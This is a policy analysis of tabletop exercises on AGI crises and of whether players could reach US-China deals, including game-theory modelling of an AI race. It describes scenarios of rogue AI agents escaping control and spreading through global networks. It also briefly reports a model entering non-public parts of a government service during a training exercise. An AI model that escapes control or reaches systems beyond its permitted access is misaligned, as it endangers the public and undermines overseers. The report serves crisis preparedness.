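# Whether players reach international deals in tabletop exercises on AGI crises

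## What these exercises are and what counts as a deal in them

A tabletop exercise is a discussion-based simulation in which players take on assigned roles and work out how they would respond to a crisis written in advance. Militaries and policy elites were once the main users of the method, but classrooms, nonprofits, startups and think tanks now use it too, according to *Rehearsing the Future*, a forum essay on the subject. Since about 2019, a growing number of organisers have applied it to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The crisis might be a cyberattack that nobody can trace, an AI system that has escaped control, or news that China intends to reach AGI within a year. One possible response is an arrangement between governments.

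AGI usually means AI that can do essentially any intellectual task at human level or better, though people disagree about the definition. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, give that definition and a rival one based on how fast a system could reach superhuman ability. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found that players' views of how much time the government had left depended on what they took AGI to be.

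Smith and colleagues argue that because AGI's effects could be large and nobody can say much about the form they will take, a government is unlikely to get far by making policy beforehand. Its policy will more probably take shape in response to particular incidents. Officials can still plan for such incidents, and Girven, who works on the games at the research organisation RAND, describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". Games suit this purpose because researchers can use them before they know which factors matter, by watching experienced people argue and noting which questions keep coming up.

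Governments have done some of this themselves. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, brought several agencies together to think through an AI arms race with China, including trade wars, real wars and possibly the arrival of AGI, according to Briefly's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?* In Canada the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full day of scenarios in spring 2025 with the think tank CIGI, which published the results as *AI National Security Scenarios*. Wilkins (2026) reported in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* that leading AI labs are also running war games, about a political revolt against their products. In August 2026 CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recommended an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing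 AGI, in which an agreement would be at most one option among several.

### RAND's Day After format

Much of the published material comes from RAND, a nonprofit American research organisation, and uses a single format, which RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI calls the Day After exercise. The center runs these exercises on a platform named Infinite Potential and funds its work from operating income and philanthropic gifts. RAND researchers described a Day After method in a 2003 book on defence decisions, before the format was used for AGI.

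A run takes two hours and requires no preparation. RAND chose this format so that it can run the same scenario with many different groups. Smith and colleagues reason that a wide range of experience is valuable when nobody knows which consequences of AGI will matter.

Each exercise has 10 to 16 players, whom RAND chooses for their careers, institutional experience and knowledge. In RAND's national security games, they play members of the Principals Committee, where US cabinet-level national security officials meet. Whoever plays the Treasury secretary should look after the Treasury's interests but need not imitate any real secretary. In the four runs that Smith and colleagues describe, current and former government principals and staff filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33. The facilitator, who runs the exercise, plays the National Security Advisor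 who has called the meeting and is meant to draw out the players' opinions.

In turn 1, the first round of play, an expert briefs the players from invented intelligence reports and public news, and they ask questions. The facilitator then leads them through objectives, options and likely consequences, using courses of action that their imaginary staffs have drawn up, and they settle on a recommendation to the President. In turn 2 the situation changes, usually for the worse. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, for example, the players first face a huge cyberattack by an unknown attacker that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in game time, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out and are spreading through digital systems worldwide. After another briefing and debate, the facilitator asks the players to reconsider what they recommended in turn 1. Some runs add a "backcast",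 in which the group considers what somebody could have done earlier to prevent the crisis or make it less severe.

The scenario is set 12 to 18 months after the day of play. Players are to assume that technology and world politics have changed little by then, except where the scenario specifies changes. This makes diplomacy much harder, because a hotline or treaty that does not exist on the day of play does not exist in the game unless the writers have added it. Players who want one have to create it during an emergency.

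Dedicated notetakers record the discussion. RAND analysts later compare the notes from several runs of a scenario and publish an after-action report in a fixed format. It lists key issues (the judgments on which players' recommendations depended), capabilities that players wished the government already had, and playbooks (plans they wanted someone to have written and tested). Notetakers also record what a discussion only implies, so the lists can include items that no player explicitly proposed. An understanding with Beijing can appear in such a report as a response that some players favoured or a plan they wanted prepared in advance, but not as something Beijing accepted.

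The series has grown quickly. In October 2025, Girven counted 52 runs across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to 13 or 14 people per two-hour run. By August 2026, RAND reported "hundreds" of simulations on its page *"Day After" AGI Games*.

### Who sits on the other side

A reader who wants to know about international deals should first ask of any exercise who is playing the other country.

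In a Day After exercise, all the players form one group, and nobody plays the other side. In the national security games, that group advises one government. The European version also uses a single group. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials played a cabinet. If such a group decides to telephone Beijing, there is no Chinese team to refuse or bargain, and the organisers have written the scenario beforehand. The players can therefore recommend a deal but not conclude one. In the Principals Committee games, the committee only advises the President, who would have to agree before any offer went out.

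This limit does little harm to RAND's aim of finding out what the US government should prepare, but it matters a great deal for anyone who reads the reports as evidence about diplomacy. If ten former officials and analysts in Washington all favour working with China against a runaway AI, that is evidence of what people like them want and the beliefs under which they want it, but not of whether China would agree.

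A deal can fail when an exercise has more than one team. The best-documented game of this kind is Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments and AI companies. According to *Intelligence Rising*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State universities developed the game, which has gone through five versions, including an online role-play and a board game. Work on it began in 2019, and players use cards and dice, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues draw on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 games in four years.

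In each round the teams choose actions, develop technology and negotiate with one another, and the facilitator then tells them the results. This gives the facilitator much more power than a National Security Advisor who chairs a discussion. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a 12-player session in Paris that its reporter attended. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator ruled that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. A deal in such a game needs the consent of real people on another team who are trying to do well for their own side, but the facilitator still largely decides what the deal achieves.

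The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, also runs tabletop exercises in which someone plays China and can bargain. Its members say they drew partly on these exercises for a later scenario, *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026).

But having an opponent does not by itself make a deal possible. Some games give two sides a fixed list of moves, and if the list contains no offers, the players cannot negotiate. One example is *Red Kraken*, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, ran in July 2026 with members of two US House committees. It simulated a cyber conflict during a crisis over Taiwan and did not involve AGI. A bipartisan group played Washington, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing.

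Each side had a limited supply of tokens to spread over ten "attack surfaces". Five were traditional targets, such as ports and freight rail, and five belonged to the newer AI layer, such as logistics software. A side won a surface by placing three more tokens on it than its opponent did. The game resembles Colonel Blotto, in which two commanders divide their troops among several battlefields without knowing how the other has divided theirs, except that the Red Kraken agent could respond to the American defences. Any surface one side won was lost to the other, so no bargain could leave both better off. The game can show where defenders leave gaps, but not whether the two sides would agree to a truce, because the designers did not include that option.

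### From a phone line to a treaty

Players use "deal" and similar words loosely. Some players in the Two Moonshots games, for instance, favoured steps towards an "entente" with China, which could mean anything from regular talks to a formal pact. It helps to sort arrangements by how much they oblige each side to do.

The least demanding deal is a back channel, a private line of communication that rival governments set up before they need it. It commits them to little more than answering each other. The United States and China are roughly at this stage in reality. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, report that the September 2026 summit in Washington between Presidents Trump and Xi ended without a formal AI agreement, though US officials had announced plans for an AI incident line before the two leaders met.

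Joint emergency action is more demanding, because both governments have to act at about the same time against a shared danger. In the Robot Insurgency runs, for example, players discussed locking down networks so that a rogue AI agent could not spread. Such action may be expensive and may reveal weaknesses in a government's systems to its rival. But it can be over in days or weeks, and neither side has to give up its place in the AI race.

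A mutual pause is an agreement by two or more sides to stop or slow the development of more capable AI. Each side that agrees to one risks its place in the race to AGI. The size of that risk depends on the first-mover advantage, which is the lasting benefit, if any, of reaching AGI before a rival. A player who thinks this advantage is enormous has more to lose by stopping, and more to lose by being wrong about whether the other side has stopped, because a rival who cheats for a few months might win everything. A player who expects whoever gets there second to catch up without much trouble can accept a pause on weaker assurances.

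A treaty with verification, which lets each side check that the other is keeping its word, is at the top of the scale. "Plan A", a proposal by Larsen and colleagues for the United States, China and the rest of the world, describes in full what this might involve. Under the plan, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public, and lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. States also enter a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction", a phrase modelled on nuclear deterrence, with computing power at stake. A separate supplement sets out the verification plan. Players could not negotiate a treaty of that size in a two-hour exercise, so a recommendation to "seek a treaty" at the end of one gives only a general direction.

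Where a chip deal falls on this scale depends on what a party gets in return for access to AI chips or limits on computing power. A government might offer chips in exchange for a pause, or for a concession unrelated to AI.

Whatever a government aims for, it must meet much the same conditions to reach a deal. It must know what has happened, which after an attack or accident means attribution, or establishing who or what caused it. It must prefer a deal to its best alternative, which is whatever it expects to get if talks fail. It also needs a channel to the other side, something the other side values, and enough time. Single-government exercises give evidence about the first two conditions. On the rest they offer only the players' opinions, and testing whether an offer is good enough requires a player on the other side who can reject it.

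The table lists the main exercises, including two RAND series that are not mainly about China. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on games about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, which had 119 participants in all. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma and colleagues, 2026) covers games about economic disruption, with players from government, business and civil society.

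| Exercise | Organiser and account | Date | Runs | Design | Could players conclude a deal with another state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | RAND; Predd and colleagues | Published October 2025 | 6 | One government | No |
| Robot Insurgency | RAND; Smith and colleagues | Played from spring 2025, published October 2025 | 4 | One government | No |
| Viral Uplift | RAND; Shenk and colleagues | Published April 2026 | 10 | One group | No |
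| Economic Crisis; Business and Civil Society | RAND; Sytsma and colleagues | Played April 2025 to May 2026 | 26 | One group | No |
| European cabinet exercises | RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila; Shamir and colleagues | Published July 2026 | 3 | One government | No |
| AI National Security Scenarios | CIGI and Canada's Privy Council Office | Spring 2025 | 1 | Breakout groups discussing scenarios | No |
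| Intelligence Rising | University researchers; Gruetzemacher and colleagues | In development since 2019 | 43 | Several teams | Yes |
| AI Futures Project tabletops | AI Futures Project; Larsen and colleagues | Before and after *AI 2040* (July 2026) | Separate sessions, some described by players | Several sides | Yes |
| Red Kraken | CSIS | July 2026 | 1 | Two sides, fixed moves | No |

The four American RAND reports in the table cover 46 runs, a minority of the "hundreds" of simulations RAND has played. Of the 46, 26 dealt with economic and social disruption. The main RAND evidence on what American players would do about China when AGI itself is the emergency comes from ten runs, six of Two Moonshots and four of Robot Insurgency.

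## Emergency channels to China when an AI is out of control

The Robot Insurgency scenario gives American players an unusually good reason to work with China. In the second turn, rogue agents have taken over factories and are damaging economies and armed forces around the world, so China has as much to fear from them as the United States does. Players in all four runs wanted to cooperate, but by then the organisers had told them who the attacker was. The first turn, when they did not know, is harder.

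RAND held the four runs over two months beginning in spring 2025, with very different groups. By Smith and colleagues' figures, the fourth run had 11 of the 17 current and former officials and no analysts, while the third had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. RAND invited officials from the Departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies, and the former officials included deputy secretaries. A view that came up in all four runs therefore had some support among both officials and think-tank staff. How much is harder to tell, because Smith and colleagues don't report votes or how many participants held each view. "All exercises" may mean a few people in each run. The organisers also made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action as they went along.

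### What players would do depended on who had attacked

In the first turn, the attack strikes autonomous vehicles, drones and robots, as well as the systems that control water and power. A fictional intelligence assessment describes similar attacks in other countries.

All four groups argued over who was behind the attack, and their advice on China depended on the suspect. If Beijing had launched it, players considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would stop China from moving elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, players thought the United States might need a broad international coalition, and wanted China in it. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks before the AI spread further.

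A cautious government with three suspects would normally take some steps against each. Players thought this would fail because the steps would undermine one another. They reasoned that it would be very hard to mobilise quickly against China in the Taiwan Strait or the South China Sea while asking Beijing for deep collaboration against an AI. Chinese commanders would see the ships and aircraft moving and would have to prepare for the worst. If Washington guessed wrong, it might threaten war against the country whose help it most needs, or show an enemy which of its defences had failed.

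In all four runs, players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses and preventive action, even if that action was itself disruptive. Some of these measures would be domestic, such as disconnecting vulnerable infrastructure. But a committee worried about further attacks is also less likely to give Beijing the benefit of the doubt.

Players looked for "no-regret" responses, meaning steps that make sense whoever the attacker is. They suggested strengthening cyberdefences around critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating possibly compromised data centres, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. The American government could take all of these steps without talking to anyone abroad. Smith and colleagues list no message to Beijing among them, although asking whether China's own systems were under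 attack might be useful in all three cases. A denial alone would be weak evidence, because a guilty government would deny responsibility too. Samples of the agent's code or records from damaged Chinese systems would be stronger evidence, because American analysts could check them. When players later asked for a channel to China, they wanted to coordinate a response to a rogue AI. The same channel might do more good in the first turn, if it helped both governments work out sooner what they were facing.

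Attribution also involves establishing intent, as well as choosing among the three suspects. Players wanted a way to trace an AI agent's origin or owner and, separately, to find out whether an attack was deliberate or accidental. If an agent escaped by accident from a Chinese laboratory, China would be responsible for the damage without having attacked anyone, and it might also be the country best able to stop the agent. None of the three responses quite fits that case. The government also couldn't count on a fast answer from its own staff. Players noted that most AI talent is in private companies, and officials would also need information from the owners or operators of the affected networks.

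RAND's organisers confirmed the culprit in turn 2, so the players avoided this problem. A real Principals Committee might wait much longer for confirmation and would then have to convince Beijing. Chinese officials would have their own list of suspects, probably with the United States near the top. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy has warned that, where major powers already distrust each other, AI-enabled cyber incidents "could easily be misinterpreted as intentional escalation".

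### A line to Beijing before the emergency

Once players in all four runs knew they faced a rogue AI, they called international cooperation vital, including with China. They wanted the government to set up a back channel to Beijing in advance, specifically for this risk. Officials on both sides could use it to learn about the threat and, in an emergency, to coordinate their actions. Smith and colleagues report that players also asked for ready-made plans for rapid diplomacy, because they thought it would be difficult to set up communication with other governments in the time the scenario allowed.

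Some of the players' ideas would be dangerous to carry out without an emergency channel to China. In every run they wanted to counterattack, with options ranging from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. The AI agents were spreading worldwide, so some infected machines would be in or near China. If the United States set off a pulse weapon there without warning, Chinese officers could easily mistake it for the start of a war.

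Although players were interested in cooperating with China, they were strongly concerned that China or another state would take advantage of the United States while Washington was busy with a huge cyberattack, and they asked for flexible options to deter this. A government can want both cooperation and deterrence. During the Cold War, Washington kept crisis contacts with Moscow while trying to deter it. But a milder form of the conflict that players saw in the first turn recurs here, because forces sent to deter a Chinese move against Taiwan may look much like forces sent to start a fight. Smith and colleagues list the requests for deterrence and for a back channel but don't explain how players would have reconciled them. One practical answer is that deterrence makes the channel more necessary, because American officials would need some way to tell Beijing what the deployment was for.

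In one of the runs, players raised a more basic problem. An AI that had spread as far as the one in the scenario would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so the government could not rely on ordinary communications to reach companies, partner countries or civil society. A hotline that ran over the same networks might fail or carry messages that neither side could trust. Only one group brought this up, but the objection is technical, so its strength does not depend on how many people thought of it. Anyone who builds a line for this kind of emergency has to assume that the AI has already compromised the phone system.

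By the second turn, many players also doubted that any response would work. They said that if a rogue AI had caused the attack, the agents might have spread too far for anyone to stop them. This limits what a joint lockdown could achieve and strengthens the case for making contact early, while few systems are infected, although neither government can be sure at that stage that an AI is responsible.

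Another exercise from the same spring did have people playing China, alongside other foreign actors and American bodies such as the CIA and the State Department. *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), by the American nonprofit the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a simulation the institute ran on 8 April 2025 at a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington. The simulation began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. The organisers then added signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and the possibility that China had discovered AGI.

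The write-up mentions no call, offer or agreement between the American and Chinese players, so it gives no evidence on whether a Chinese team would have answered a call. It does support RAND's finding on attribution, because these teams also struggled to work out how to verify intelligence and what response would be proportionate. Peter Huang, who attended, said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these contingencies, and doubted that anyone could write one to cover them all.

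### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The two governments briefly had something like the channel that players wanted. American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel did not continue after the American administration changed. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had then gone more than two years without an official dialogue on AI. RAND ran the exercise during this gap, and the scenario also takes place then, in late 2025 or early 2026, so the players were right to think they would have to start almost from nothing.

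Interest revived in the spring of 2026. The newspaper story *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that American officials quietly explored an emergency AI channel before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Officials told the newspaper that the discussions arose from alarm in both capitals over Mythos, a powerful new model from the American company Anthropic.

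Accounts differ on whether the May summit then produced a signed agreement on AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists the results of the visit, including two new boards for trade and investment and a Chinese order for 200 Boeing aircraft, but does not mention AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson as saying that the two presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue about it. The spokesperson mentioned no signed document. This evidence suggests that the presidents agreed in May only to hold talks, and that the incident channel came later.

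On 20 September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two sides agreed to keep talking about AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Four days later, China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue as part of their latest round of economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

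The incident channel came out of Xi's visit to Washington that week. Late on 25 September, a few hours after Kelly and colleagues had reported no formal AI agreement, the White House published a list of results that included two arrangements on AI: a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China's government confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence" wherever the Chinese one has "AI". The difference probably matters little, since "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, as Berkowitz (2026) explains in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed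 forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

These statements show that Beijing is willing to have such a line, at least in calm conditions and while it has to give up almost nothing. RAND's exercise could not show China's answer.

By mid-November neither government had announced that the channel was working. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters on 10 November that there had been conversations at a technical level but nothing to announce, and called the matter "a work in progress" (IANS, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026). In a speech in New York the same day, Bessent spoke of a channel for rapid warnings that the two countries still planned to establish (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but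 Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it, which incidents would count or what either side should do after an alert. The governments had promised a second round of the dialogue for November but had not announced a separate date. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported a warm meeting that left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

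### How the planned channel would fare in a Robot Insurgency

The September 2026 plan provides part of what the RAND players asked for. A regular dialogue could build the familiarity with the threat that they wanted, and with a line already in place, they would not have to create one during a crisis. They also wanted to use the line to coordinate a response, but neither government has publicly described any joint action that would follow a warning.

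The scenario also exposes a gap in the channel's purpose. According to EconoTimes, Bessent described it as a way for either government to tell the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. This suits a case in which a government knows one of its companies has lost control of a system. Something similar, though far less serious, happened in June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that individual records had been accessed. If the service had been Chinese, an early message from Washington could have kept Beijing from treating the intrusion as American espionage.

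In Robot Insurgency, however, nobody knows in the first turn whose agents these are, or even that AI agents are responsible, so neither government could report the incident as its own. The channel would help at that stage only if the two sides had agreed beforehand to use it for attacks of unknown origin, including those that each suspects the other of launching. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two sides still lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a shared understanding of how to respond, so one side could misread a technical failure as an attack.

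The channel may also be fragile because it now runs through the trade talks. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side in Geneva in 2024. In 2026 the first dialogue took place within the trade talks, and China's commerce ministry expects follow-up work to go through the same mechanism, according to the Global Times. This gives the subject the attention of senior officials who meet often, but it also ties the AI talks to a trade truce that the two presidents extended in September by only two months, according to ABC News.

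## Choosing between an understanding with China, a race and sabotage

In the second turn of Robot Insurgency, China and the United States have a common enemy. In RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, China is instead the rival that may reach AGI first, and the players disagreed about whether they wanted an understanding with Beijing.

The scenario opens with reports from American intelligence agencies that the Chinese Communist Party has decided on a "moonshot", a $200 billion programme meant to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company says its system has crossed a performance threshold that the company regards as AGI, and asks for direct government support. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, RAND, 2025) urged the government to plan for a similar contingency, in which a technological surprise puts China ahead. Neither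 development is an attack, so the players had to decide how much to risk over something that might never happen.

### What players feared most

The main disagreement, according to Predd and colleagues, came from how players ranked two dangers. Some thought the technology's threat to humanity mattered less than the threat of falling behind China, so they recommended speeding up American progress or acting to counter China's. Others gave more weight to safety and were prepared to recommend sacrificing some of America's advantage over China to reach an "entente" that would serve long-term human security. The report's key takeaways give no numbers for either camp.

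Players don't need a particular view of the Chinese government's character to favor either an understanding or a race. A player could regard China as hostile and still want an understanding, because an uncontrolled AI would threaten Americans whichever country built it. A player could also take the safety risks seriously and still want to race, if they expected a Chinese AGI to be more dangerous than an American one.

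Some of the players' advice is compatible with either an understanding with China or a race. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation to remove bottlenecks for AI companies, and they saw opportunities to give laboratories access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. The US government could do all this while talking to China, although Chinese officials might well conclude that the talks were a cover for a race. Countering China's AI programme is harder to combine with diplomacy, because China would have to decide whether to retaliate. Players also considered options that might help American AI but undermine strategic and crisis stability, which roughly means that neither side has much reason to strike first or escalate.

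Before choosing, players wanted to know whether the claims they had heard were true. Neither a 12-month target nor $200 billion shows that a plan will work. The American company had an obvious reason to exaggerate, since it wanted the government's help. Girven lists credible technical verification among the needs that came up across the six runs. An inflated estimate of China's progress could lead officials to support unnecessary concessions or unnecessary sabotage.

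The company's announcement also changes what the United States might give up by reaching an understanding with China. In the first turn, it would be seeking an understanding with a country that hopes to overtake it. By the second, the United States may already have AGI, and an understanding could mean giving up its lead. Players who believed that whoever got AGI first would keep a lasting advantage might then see less reason to bargain. But if Beijing learned of the company's claim, its officials would face much the same choice the Americans had faced a turn earlier, and those who feared falling behind would want to counter the American programme.

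Nobody played those officials in Two Moonshots. Intelligence Rising has rival teams, and governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes took military action to stop the leading country from deploying its AI, according to Axios. Therefore, even an American who cares only about winning has some reason to want an understanding with China after taking the lead.

A government that made such a deal would also need its companies to comply. Players wanted a framework for the government to work with the firms that develop advanced AI, mainly so that the two could collaborate as the technology grew more powerful. The framework would also matter to China, because an American promise of restraint would be of little use if an American company could ignore it. Since the company has asked for help, the US government could attach conditions to its support.

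RAND intends to look for patterns across scenarios as well as within them. Girven expected further reports, on scenarios from Cyber Surprise to Robot Insurgency, to lead eventually to a synthesis. It would be useful to know whether people who want to cooperate with China against a rogue AI still want to when China is pulling ahead.

### How long a lead would last

Players wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would bring a durable first-mover advantage. A six-month lead is worth little if the rival can then copy the technology, but a great deal if the leader can use its AI to improve the next one faster than anyone else can catch up. Players debated what would go wrong for American security if China reached AGI first, and each player's answer affected how much instability they would risk to prevent it.

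Players could also read the same intelligence report and disagree completely about how urgent it was because they defined AGI differently. A player who meant human-level AI might imagine China spending years putting its AGI to work in factories and the armed forces, while one who meant a system that quickly becomes superhuman might consider a few weeks' lead decisive.

Predd and colleagues found that players who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Such haste is bad for diplomacy, because someone who thinks AGI will settle the contest within months may expect to lose it while negotiating.

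CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and argues that building it first would not automatically make either country dominant. The country would still have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do, do them at a lower cost than the alternatives, and turn the results into wealth, power and influence, and it might fail at some point in that process.

CNAS identifies five ways AGI could shift the balance between the two powers: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control, and the political effects that follow. Loss of control could make building AGI first a disadvantage, if the country that did so also suffered the worst of the damage. CNAS calls its method "informed speculation". Its analysis cannot rule out the rapid takeoff that worries some players, but it shows that many steps lie between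 owning an AGI and dominating a rival.

CNAS also questions whether China is running the race that Two Moonshots describes. It says AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities, but China's AI community does not treat it as the overriding goal that Silicon Valley does, and may never do so. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly argues that constraints on the industry and Beijing's policy priorities have led Chinese developers to compete along other lines of progress. Two Moonshots removed this uncertainty by giving China a crash programme. That is reasonable in an exercise about an emergency, but it gave the players a more committed opponent than the real China may be. They might have pushed less hard for countermeasures if the intelligence reports had described a country more interested in putting existing AI to use.

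### Why both might race when both would rather not

Washington and Beijing might race even if both decided they would be better off holding back, because each would have to worry about what the other was doing. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) use game theory to work out when this happens in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*.

The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at RAND in 1950. Two suspects, questioned separately, can each stay silent or betray the other. Each gets a better result by betraying, whatever the other does. Yet if both betray, both end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

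In the AGI version, two countries choose simultaneously between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, which puts less effort into reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first receives a benefit A, and the other receives a benefit B from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

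Both countries always prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, because their chances of winning are the same in both cases but in the race each also loses c. However, a country can improve its chances by accelerating alone. The expected gain is (½ − x)(A − B), the increase in its chance of being first multiplied by the value of being first. If that gain is larger than c, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, they are in a coordination game, where neither has a reason to abandon mutual restraint or a mutual race on its own.

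To illustrate the difference, suppose that A is 100, B is 40, and a country that holds back while its rival accelerates still has a 30 percent chance of being first. Accelerating alone then brings an expected gain of 12, before accounting for the danger.

| What the countries do | Expected payoffs if the danger costs 5 | Expected payoffs if the danger costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 70 each | 70 each |
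| One accelerates alone | 77 for the one that accelerates, 53 for the other | 62 for the one that accelerates, 38 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 65 each | 50 each |

When the danger lowers both countries' payoffs by 5, a country can raise its payoff from 70 to 77 by breaking the deal. Its rival can see this and will race too, so both end up with 65. When the danger lowers payoffs by 20, breaking the deal reduces a country's payoff from 70 to 62, so it would keep the deal if it trusted the other side to do the same. But if it expects the other side to race, it still does better by racing, with 50 instead of 38, because the rival has already exposed both countries to the danger and holding back no longer avoids it.

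How much trust a deal needs depends on the same numbers. A country that holds back gives up the expected gain of 12 whatever its rival does, and it avoids the loss of 20 only if the rival holds back too. Holding back is therefore worthwhile only if the country thinks its rival is more than 60 percent likely (12 in 20) to do the same. That threshold would fall to 30 percent if the loss were 40, and rise to about 92 percent if it were 13. A deal that both countries prefer and neither wants to break can therefore fail because they fear each other.

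The players in Two Moonshots disagreed about roughly these quantities. Those who expected a lasting first-mover advantage thought A was far larger than B, while those who stressed safety thought c was large. The model assumes that the two governments see these quantities the same way, but the Americans in RAND's exercises could not agree among themselves.

If Washington rated the danger at 20 and Beijing rated it at 5, Beijing would accelerate whatever Washington did. If Washington understood this, it would accelerate too. The deal fails if either government doubts the danger, even if the other would have kept it. Abraham and colleagues conclude that incentives will keep favouring acceleration until the two countries have ways to coordinate that rest on common knowledge of the risks. This is a demanding condition, because each government must see the danger, know that the other sees it, and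 know that the other knows this.

*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In RAND's model, restraint is rational only when the danger outweighs the gain from accelerating alone and each side is confident enough about the other.

The prisoners in the original story cannot talk to each other, as RAND noted in a newsletter about the study, but governments can. How much talking helps depends on which game they are in. In a coordination game, each side wants to keep its promise and only needs to be convinced that the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by breaking its promise, so the promise by itself changes little. The regular AI dialogue that the two governments agreed to in September 2026 might do a lot of good in a coordination game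 but very little in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Whether anyone would notice cheating in time

Countries can change their pace over time, so Abraham and colleagues also study a game with many rounds. In ordinary repeated games, the threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation if nobody knows which round will be the last and the players care enough about the future. If everybody knows when the game will end, cooperation breaks down. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so both sides cheat then. That removes the reason for restraint in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

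AGI adds a complication, because its arrival ends the game. A country that cheats and gets AGI in the same round never faces retaliation.

The study considers a strategy called the "grim trigger", under which both countries hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. If we ignore what the countries earn from AI before AGI arrives, restraint lasts under the study's formula when c is larger than the gain from accelerating alone multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives in the current round.

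In the example with a danger of 5, the two countries could not sustain a deal in a single round. Suppose now that AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round. The cheater's head start is worth only 1.2 on average, because the other country will probably have time to respond, and the cheater loses 5 in the race that follows. Each country therefore does better to keep the deal. If the chance is 70 percent, the head start is worth 8.4 and cheating is the better choice. The deal breaks down once the chance passes about 42 percent.

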